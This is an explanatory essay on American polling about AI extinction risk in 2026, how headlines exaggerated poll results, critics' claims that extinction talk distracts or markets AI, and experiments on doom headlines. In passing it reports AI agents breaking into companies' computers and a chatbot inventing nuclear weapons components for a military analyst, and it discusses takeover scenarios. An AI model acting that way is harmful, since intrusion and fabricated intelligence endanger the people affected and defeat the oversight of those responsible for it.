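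Asking people to choose between two goals can show priorities that are not visible when they rate each goal separately. In AP-NORC's poll, people could call both human control and technological innovation very important. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, and 81 percent chose safety while 14 percent chose innovation, as reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But respondents who wanted both had to pick one, so the result exaggerates how divided people are.

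Offering a middle option can change what a poll appears to show about public opinion of AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 34 percent said more good, and 13 percent had no opinion. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar question about society in general, with the extra option of equal amounts of harm and good. On that question, 52 percent chose equal amounts, 39 percent said more harm, and 9 percent said more good. A journalist could truthfully write that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, or that most think the harm and the good are about equal.

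CNN's question about superhuman intelligence seems to have had no middle option either, since 88 percent of respondents were concerned and the other 12 percent were excited. People who were mildly curious, or both worried and hopeful, would have had to choose one of those two answers.

None of the questions described so far let people answer in their own words. Gallup has asked Americans an open question for decades, to name the most important problem facing the country. Researchers who study agenda-setting often use the answers because people have to think of the problem themselves. Someone who says "AI" unprompted gives stronger evidence that the issue was already on their mind than someone who agrees that AI is concerning after a pollster brings it up. An open question would therefore be a stricter test of whether September's coverage put extinction on people's minds.

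### Nearer worries

Most people who think AI could kill everyone don't treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2 percent expected extinction and included it. Those who left it out may not fully believe their own answer about extinction, or they may think it is far away or that no politician can prevent it.

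After the September coverage began, CNN found that nearly two thirds of registered voters called AI and data centers extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 6 percent in The Argument's poll, because CNN's voters could call any number of issues important, while The Argument's could name only two. CNN also combined AI with data centers, which many Americans oppose for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data center for their reasons in March 2026, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

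When pollsters ask about several dangers of AI, more people usually worry about the immediate ones. In a YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance. Quinnipiac found in March that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

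Chapman University asks Americans every year how much they fear a range of things. In 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The fear that AI would harm the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and the fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. Neither harm would require a superintelligence. These fears fit Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk better than the idea of a sudden takeover, though people can have them without believing in any kind of existential risk.

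These results make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has replaced the public's other worries about AI. But they don't rule out that it has drawn some attention away from them, since concern about misinformation might have been even higher without it.

### Before and after September

The best available comparison shows almost no change since September 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, found that 55 percent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53 percent in the September release, which has the same title, and the difference could be due to chance. The large increase came earlier, from 44 percent in April 2025.

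Gallup's results also show that opinion was becoming more negative before Coxon resigned. The share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Gallup had published the 2026 figure by 7 September. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so the September coverage did not cause the increase in negative views among Americans in these surveys.

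Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a poor test of that coverage's effect. Someone who comes to believe that AI might kill everyone in 2034 could still expect it to be useful in daily life until then. The question about human survival would be a better test, but the March release includes no such question. In March, 80 percent were concerned about AI in general, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In September, the same share, 38 percent, were very concerned about the threat to human survival. The match may be a coincidence, or many people may have one level of worry about AI and report it whatever the pollster asks about.

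At least one pollster did find a change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports an *Economist*/YouGov poll of Americans, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's results, because warnings of extinction could make the risks seem more serious without changing what people expect from AI in their daily lives.

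Combining different companies' polls into a trend can be misleading. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 percent of respondents in a January 2026 Fox News poll said AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. Read as a trend, these figures would mean that Americans grew calmer between May and late September, even though September was the most alarming month of AI news so far. More likely, the pollsters reached different kinds of people and worded their questions differently. For the same reason, the difference between YouGov's 53 percent in October 2025 and Politico's 63 percent in September 2026 does not show a ten-point rise.

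Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare because most surveys are snapshots. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has one of the better baselines. It asked 1,330 adults a set of core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked 1,320 adults the same questions in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the center repeats the questions, it will be able to compare opinion after September with two earlier measurements.

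Even that comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the news coverage. In the same weeks, Trump called the warnings a hoax, candidates campaigned on data centers, and people were still learning about AI agents that had broken into companies' computers. Somebody who became more afraid may have been reacting to the break-ins themselves. Researchers would need to compare people who saw the coverage with similar people who didn't, but few Americans can have missed it in September 2026.

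### How "moderate risk" became "terrified"

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, reported the Politico poll. The headline uses the word "terrified," but Public First asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. The majority also includes the 26 percent who called the risk moderate, and without them only 37 percent called it significant or almost certain. The word "now" implies that people used to be less afraid, but the article gives no earlier figure. The text is less extreme than the headline, beginning with "some apocalyptic fears" and reporting that 22 percent saw little or no risk.

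Other headlines about the same poll were closer to the question it asked. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave the right number but also described a judgement about risk as fear. The Express Tribune's "Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity" is accurate and barely longer than Landymore's headline, so lack of space doesn't justify Landymore's wording.

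Coverage of the other polls changed their findings in similar ways. International Business Times turned Quinnipiac's "concerned" into "fear", although nearly half of the 73 percent were only somewhat concerned. Android Central's headline said that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", but many of them had said only that this was somewhat likely. Jain's headline instead understated the finding, saying that voters who had called extinction likely think AI "could" end humanity. It also said that they "don't care", but the poll showed only that they cared more about at least two other issues.

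Headlines can also overstate poll results about present harms. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers the March result on daily life. Someone who expects AI to be slightly more annoying than useful would have answered "more harm than good", but might not agree that AI is likely to harm them. The article also describes the rise from 44 to 55 percent as an 11 percent increase, when it was an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25 percent.

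*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on the Chapman survey, which ranks fears by how many people have them, not by how strong they are. If six people in ten fear what AI will do to politics and five fear a relative falling seriously ill, AI ranks higher, even if all five would be far more frightened by the illness. The survey's wording was "becoming seriously ill", which Futurism changed to cancer. The picture above the article shows a robot with guns, which has little to do with harm to the political process.

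Tangermann quotes a Chapman sociologist, Ashley Wendell Kranjac, who warned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story". But the article says fear of AI "has reached a fever pitch" and presents Politico's figures on the destruction of humanity as a similar finding. Readers in late October could easily conclude that a second survey had confirmed the panic of September, although Chapman had asked about different fears several months earlier.

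Like the journalists, Quinnipiac chose the most dramatic number. It put the 73 percent in the headline of its own press release and left out the comparison between humans and autonomous agents. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, quoted beneath the headline, stressed that comparison, saying that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. International Business Times quoted O'Neill too, but its headline mentioned the threat to survival and not the harmful use of AI by humans, which worried more people.

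### Other countries and experts

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the other countries. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited. Kim was reporting American fears to a South Korean audience, and South Korea had the lowest share of mainly concerned adults, at 16 percent.

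Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction, so the survey can't show whether Koreans are also less afraid of superintelligence. It does show that the American polls from September don't describe public opinion everywhere. Differences in news coverage might explain part of the gap between countries, but so might differences in economic growth, trust in government or experience with the technology.

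Polls show no consistent link between familiarity with AI and fear of it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also the most likely to be very excited. Chapman, however, found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The Quinnipiac figures are based on self-rated knowledge, not use, and someone who has read a great deal about AI may seldom use it.

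Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to fear of extinction. In the YouGov survey that asked about a technology ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Many people in that industry have never worked on AI, though, so this result doesn't show how concerned AI experts are.

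Machine-learning researchers seem less pessimistic than the public. More than half of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, while the median researcher gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5 percent chance. But the researchers had to give a number, while the public chose from phrases like "somewhat likely". Some people may have chosen such a phrase because the poll gave them no other way to say that they don't like where AI is going.

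## Arguments over whether extinction talk distracts or serves the industry

Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but some critics think the public should hear less about that risk. They argue that talk of extinction crowds out attention to AI's present harms, that it advertises AI companies' products, or that it comes from a small, well-funded movement that reporters seldom mention. Critics can make any of these arguments without proving that the danger is imaginary.

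### A limited supply of attention

In June 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* published "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes them comparing doomsday warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts from the real issues. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

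Two months later, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument more concrete in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Their complaint is mainly about regulators. They argue that company laboratories publish unscientific reports about imaginary dangers, and that officials who believe these reports have less time for people AI has already hurt.

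In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that executives' warnings are convenient whether or not the executives believe them. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. If the executives hoped to change the subject, they had limited success, since candidates kept campaigning about data centers that autumn.

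The ethicist Nancy Jecker has a different explanation for why technology leaders worry about distant disasters. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she says most of these leaders will never have to fear that a sexist or ableist algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan.

Like all these critics, Agar and Vilaça assume that attention is limited. They took the phrase "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber. They distinguish worry based on new evidence, such as what ChatGPT can do, from worry prompted by sources such as the *Terminator* films. They suspect the films have made people worry too much about superintelligence, though they don't try to calculate how much worry would be appropriate. But they expect people to neglect climate change rather than biased software.

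The distraction hypothesis is true only if worries about AI compete mainly with one another for limited attention. An editor who makes room for a story about extinction might drop one about facial recognition, but might instead drop one about house prices, then commission the facial recognition story because readers have become interested in AI.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the argument into premises to see which ones hold. On their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of existential risk has four effects:

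- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The critics conclude that these effects cause people to neglect present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would hinder work on present harms. They found little support for most of the links. For instance, executives dominate policy debates even in many industries that aren't considered extinction risks, and extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of danger. They conceded that some trade-offs are real. Removing bigotry from training data, for example, might make a chatbot fairer without helping to control a superintelligence.

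Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. It also relies partly on a lack of evidence that talk of extinction causes harm, which is weaker than evidence that it causes none.

### Big bang, low bar

Price's reply to Nature's editors rests on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this rule. The argument doesn't depend on AI being likely to kill anyone.

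Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

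For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard. About 100,000 flights take off each day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of them have serious accidents, the rate is about 1 in 12 million, which Price rounds to 1 in 10 million. Price calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. Multiplying each probability by the number of people in danger shows why the limit has to be so low:

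| | Probability | People in danger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launch, managers' target | 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.00007 |
| Shuttle launch, engineers' estimate | 1 in 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Extinction from AI at Price's limit | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| Extinction from AI at researchers' median p(doom) | 1 in 20 | 8 billion | 400 million |

Even if the true risk were a thousandth of the machine-learning researchers' median estimate, it would be 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times Price's limit. By this standard, someone could dismiss the danger only if they were at least 99.99999 percent sure that it won't happen.

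Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so serious, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks a possible extinction should be treated like a possible heart attack, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to set the danger aside. Price calls Nature's dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

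The obvious objection is that anyone could use this rule to demand anything. In Bostrom's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. A campaigner could likewise imagine a catastrophe large enough to stop any project. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, and thinks we need experts to help us decide which warnings to take seriously. But he says the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the experts who warn about AI don't claim that the probability is tiny. Evan Hubinger's estimate, for example, was more than 10 percent.

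That answer is only as good as the estimates, which have no track record. Hanna and Bender think people who fear a machine takeover rely on "junk science". Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements. But those engineers had designed the part that failed, and Price acknowledges that AI experts have a much less direct link to a machine nobody has built yet.

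Even if Price is right that we shouldn't ignore a danger, that doesn't mean it should get the next dollar. Suppose a foundation expects that spending $1 million on checking hospital software would prevent ten deaths. Spending the money on controlling superintelligence would save as many lives on average only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least ten in 8 billion, or 1 in 800 million. It might do far more than that or nothing at all, and nobody can measure such a small change. Someone could therefore accept "big bang, low bar" and still put present harms first.

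The rule is also harder to apply if caution could itself lead to disaster. I. J. Good's original view was that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who shares that view risks disaster whether they build the machine or not.

### Whether the two worries help each other

Price also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, since governments will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit the choices available later. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise support measures such as auditing AI systems, which could reveal both biased and dangerous models. Price uses the critics' own word against them, calling the quarrel between the two camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

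Some critics agree that AI's present and long-term dangers are connected but would address the present ones first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that doing so would also reduce long-term risks. If a government connected AI to its nuclear weapons, a stupid system could kill millions of people as easily as a highly intelligent one, and perhaps more easily.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes an incident from the spring of 2026 that CNN had reported. An American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons program. Planes had already taken off to support an armed boarding when officials realised the mistake. Marcetic thinks people are so fixated on superintelligence that they forget the damage flawed AI can already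 do, including starting a war that could threaten the species, though he doesn't tell them to stop worrying about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk can include this kind of incident, but most headlines about extinction leave it out.

Swoboda and colleagues use the name "the Argument from Human Frailty" for the idea that if today's carelessness is the real danger, perhaps nobody needs to study superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the disaster scenarios to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. They also doubt that ordinary good practice would be enough for a machine that humanity had only one chance to get right.

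Worries about extinction and about present harms support each other only where the same measure helps with both, as an audit might. Legislators with time for only one bill would have to choose between a ban on training more powerful models, which would leave a biased recruitment program running, and a law on recruitment software, which would do nothing about a machine that improves itself.

### Extinction as a sales pitch

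A machine that could end civilisation would have to be extraordinarily capable, so warning about it can also promote it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says, "The paranoia is the marketing." It gives the example of Altman, who wrote that the transition to superintelligence might be the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle email. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings when the warnings of September 2026 appeared.

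Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks the extinction argument misuses the word "goal". Engineers can usefully describe a language model as having the goal of predicting text, but in his view it has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He argues that people who warn about extinction then treat the goal as a real cause that could lead the machine to seek power. Their best reply is that a machine can be dangerous without an inner life, just as a chess program beats nearly everyone who plays it without wanting to win.

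Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes a similar mistake about what the researchers fear. He describes Hubinger as predicting that software might become "sentient" and kill everyone, but Hubinger's post doesn't mention sentience. Bode mostly blames the media, which he thinks spread panic because they depend on advertising, and neglect corruption and the collapse of effective regulation. On this view, extinction stories benefit the media more than the AI industry. There is some evidence that such stories attract readers. According to the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Guardian journalist said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

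Marcus makes the strongest claim about money. He writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all, and that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, though he doesn't accuse the people giving the warnings of planning this. But investment and warnings could both have risen because AI was improving. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both more simply, since it attracted investors and frightened people at the same time.

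In *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Molina Avila (2025) examines how OpenAI describes AI. She finds a "dual narrative" in which AI will solve humanity's greatest problems and might also cause a catastrophe. She calls this emphasis strategic and concludes that it may divert attention from bias and disinformation. Her analysis shows that OpenAI used both themes, but a company's public statements are weak evidence of its motives and can't show whether they diverted anyone's attention.

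Companies might also want to influence the law. According to The Nation, Altman proposed rules under which only firms able to invest in AI safety could develop AI, while threatening to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned regulation. The magazine argues that talk of extinction helps established companies choose their own rules and keep out smaller rivals.

### Why a sincere warning can still make money

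Many of the people who warn about extinction have given up industry jobs or have no AI products to sell. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Academics, politicians and philanthropists joined executives in signing that year's statement on extinction.

Parts of the industry don't spread fear of AI, which also counts against the claim that fear sells it. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, argued that AI's current problems deserved our full attention, which is close to what Hanna and Bender say. Companies also seem to prefer to present AI as friendly in their television advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy commercials for AI, and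 the ones he describes show it organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the 2023 statement, argues that if industry leaders sincerely believe their systems might soon wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres immediately and hand everything over to governments. None of the leading companies has done this, but their leaders could sincerely fear the technology and still keep building it because they expect others to build it less carefully. That reasoning may be self-serving. Seymour says it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a rival to Google's DeepMind.

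Seymour, Marcus and Serazio all allow that the fear may be sincere, and they are right that this doesn't refute them, because companies can benefit from a belief they didn't invent. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the world are more likely to join a company that is trying to build superintelligence, and to raise billions of dollars for it, than people who expect AI to become a modest office tool. After ten years of this, the companies will be full of people who sincerely hold the beliefs that attract investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests another way the belief could become sincere. Technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now "seem to believe this myth themselves".

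A prediction of extinction doesn't frighten investors away, because they can ignore that risk and still act on the idea that AI is immensely powerful. Suppose a fund manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone and a 90 percent chance that AI shares will triple in value. If everyone dies, the money is worthless wherever the manager put it, so the manager needs to compare only the futures in which people survive, and in those AI shares look excellent.

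A warning that persuades governments to halt development poses a financial risk that extinction does not, because investors would survive to bear the losses. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in September 2026 while executives were calling for a slowdown. That would be expected if investors feared regulation more than extinction, although share prices fall for many reasons.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the cancer risk of cigarettes didn't make them more appealing, while the abilities that might make AI dangerous, such as planning and writing software, are also the ones customers pay for.

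### Who is warning, and who pays

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask of every story about AI out of control who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who funds their work. She thinks the answers often lead to effective altruism and the overlapping rationality movement, which grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason.

She names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as the movements' biggest funders, and says that reporters rarely mention them. She adds that journalists shouldn't present the Future of Life Institute as a small charity, because it received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Horváthová noticed a similar omission in the five British articles. Ball complains that journalists barely examined where the claims of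 September 2026 came from, and assumed that the people who make AI must know best.

A claim's source doesn't determine whether it is true. The engineers who correctly warned about *Challenger* worked for the company that made the seals. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement's disaster scenarios "riddled with holes" but doesn't identify the holes, and knowing who funds the movement wouldn't reveal them. Price warns that people who dislike a message often attack the messenger. He thinks good safety procedures should filter out such an attack "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

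That exception matters here because most readers can't check the technical arguments and have to rely on the people making them, so it is important whether those people reached their views independently. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a catastrophe at 1 to 1,000 and doubles them for each expert's independent warning. Ten experts who had worked separately would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1,000, making a catastrophe slightly more likely than not. If all ten had repeated what they read on the same forum, they would count as one expert, and the odds would be only 1 to 500.

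The numbers are invented, and real experts fall somewhere between these extremes. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, those leaders' warnings are less independent than a list of their names would suggest. But people may also hold the same ideas because they find them convincing, and someone who read an argument on LessWrong may have checked it carefully before repeating it.

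The same questions apply to the critics. Weiss-Blatt took her article from a book she was writing on the subject. Bode begins his post by asking readers for paid subscriptions. Hanna's institute studies the harms of existing AI, so it could benefit if funders moved their money from extinction to those harms. Clegg's employer was developing AI and had an obvious interest in avoiding government restrictions on it. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but a reporter who describes only one side's funding gives readers a reason to distrust that side and no way to tell whether the other deserves more trust.

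### What each argument predicts

The arguments have different consequences for readers, money and law, so researchers can test them:

| | Readers | Money | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Extinction stories make people care less about present harms | Research on present harms gets less than it would have got without the warnings | Legislators delay or drop bills on bias, fraud and deepfakes |
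| Mutual support | Extinction stories leave concern about present harms unchanged or increase it | Donors who come for one danger also pay for work on the other | Legislators pass measures, such as audits, that address both |
| Salesmanship | Warnings make AI seem more powerful and more worth buying | Investment rises after warnings by more than technical progress would explain | Companies get weak rules, or rules that only large firms can afford |
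| Sourcing | People trust a warning less once they know who funded it | Coverage grows after the movements' donors spend more | Bills resemble proposals from groups those donors support |

The predictions about money are hard to test because they depend on what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Even if annual grants for AI ethics research doubled from $10 million to $20 million, the distraction hypothesis would still be right if they would otherwise have reached $30 million. Researchers could compare countries or foundations that gave extinction different amounts of attention but were otherwise similar.

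Critics also disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. Nature's editors thought the warnings weakened the case for it, while The Nation says they help large companies get regulation that suits them. A failed safety bill would fit the first view, and a costly licensing scheme would fit the second. A strict law that the largest companies opposed, and that cost them more than their rivals, would count against both. Unless critics decide in advance which outcome they expect, they can treat almost any law, or the lack of one, as a victory for the industry.

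Evidence about readers wouldn't settle the disputes about money or law. Hanna and Bender could be right that extinction talk misleads regulators even if it doesn't affect ordinary newspaper readers. But the predictions about readers are the easiest to test, because researchers can randomly assign stories to readers, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines.

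## Experiments on what risk headlines and messages do to readers

The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who have just read about extinction will care less about AI's present harms than people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with survey experiments on 10,800 people, who were randomly assigned different texts so that differences in their answers could be attributed to what they read. They found no consistent evidence for the hypothesis.

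### Three studies of doom headlines

Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and subheadings about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, about existential risks, immediate risks, or AI's benefits, and the control group read none.

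The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could join more than one study:

| | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

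Capability meant how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixes several judgements. Someone may believe that AI could forge a president's speech, doubt that anyone will try, and think it would hardly matter if they did. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (the chance that something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did).

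The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point while the others stayed where they were. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point version of the question in Study 3.

The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

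| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of doom headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
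| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are above zero, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In Study 1, people who had read about catastrophe became more likely to think AI could also cause ordinary harm. The exception is in Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. This fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and took place three weeks later.

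### Sixty-nine hypotheses

A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, so a test of headlines that have no effect still has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a significant result. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would look significant on average, and if the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97 percent.

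The adjusted P values correct for this by raising the standard of evidence for each test when there are many. The rise of 0.36 points in likelihood is significant before the adjustment but not after it. The fall of 0.42 points in impact has an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Since 0.051 is almost as strong a result as 0.049, the fall still counts as some evidence of distraction.

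Adjusting also makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. That risk is reasonable when they want to announce a discovery, but Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusion is that they didn't find distraction, and the adjustment made that conclusion easier to reach. Their case therefore depends less on the 0.051 than on Study 3, where the fall was absent even before adjustment.

### How much distraction is still possible

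A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. It helps to know the range of effects that fit the data. For the rated impact of present harms in Study 3, anyone can work out a rough range from the estimate of 0.11 and the P value of 0.45:

1. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.
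2. Dividing 0.11 by 0.76 gives a standard error of about 0.145 points.
3. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.28 points, on each side of the estimate. It therefore runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

The doom headlines could have lowered the average rating by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale or raised it by 0.4. A fall of half a point or more would be hard to reconcile with these answers.

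Study 2's estimate is well outside that range. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between two studies about once in 90 times, though that is less surprising because this gap was picked as the widest in the table. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants lived in the UK, and each participant rated one statement about present harms, while everyone in Study 3 rated several. Averaging the two estimates gives a change of about −0.16 points, with a range from roughly −0.4 to just above zero. A small distraction effect is still possible, and it could matter if it affected a whole country's readers.

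### What a rating leaves out

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated each danger on its own scale, so they could give ten out of ten to everything. These ratings don't measure how people divide their attention, which is what the critics' argument is about. Someone might rate biased recruitment software as a nine before and after reading about extinction, but then spend their 20 minutes of news that evening on superintelligence, and the study would have recorded no change.

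The experiments also compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing. If an extinction story replaces one about wrongful arrests, readers don't learn what the other story would have taught them, even if the extinction story doesn't change their existing concerns.

Participants thought existential risks much less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of both, and of AI's benefits, about equally. This is also odd, because people picturing the end of humanity might be expected to rate its impact far higher than that of misinformation. Perhaps they were rating how strongly they felt about each subject, or had already rated lesser harms near the top of the scale and had little room to go higher.

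Stated concerns are also a poor guide to what people will do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the three ratings. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) counted real petition signatures on Change.org in an experiment about AI and jobs, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. An experiment on extinction risk would test the critics' fear much more directly if it offered participants two petitions, one on superintelligence and one on biased software, and time to read only one.

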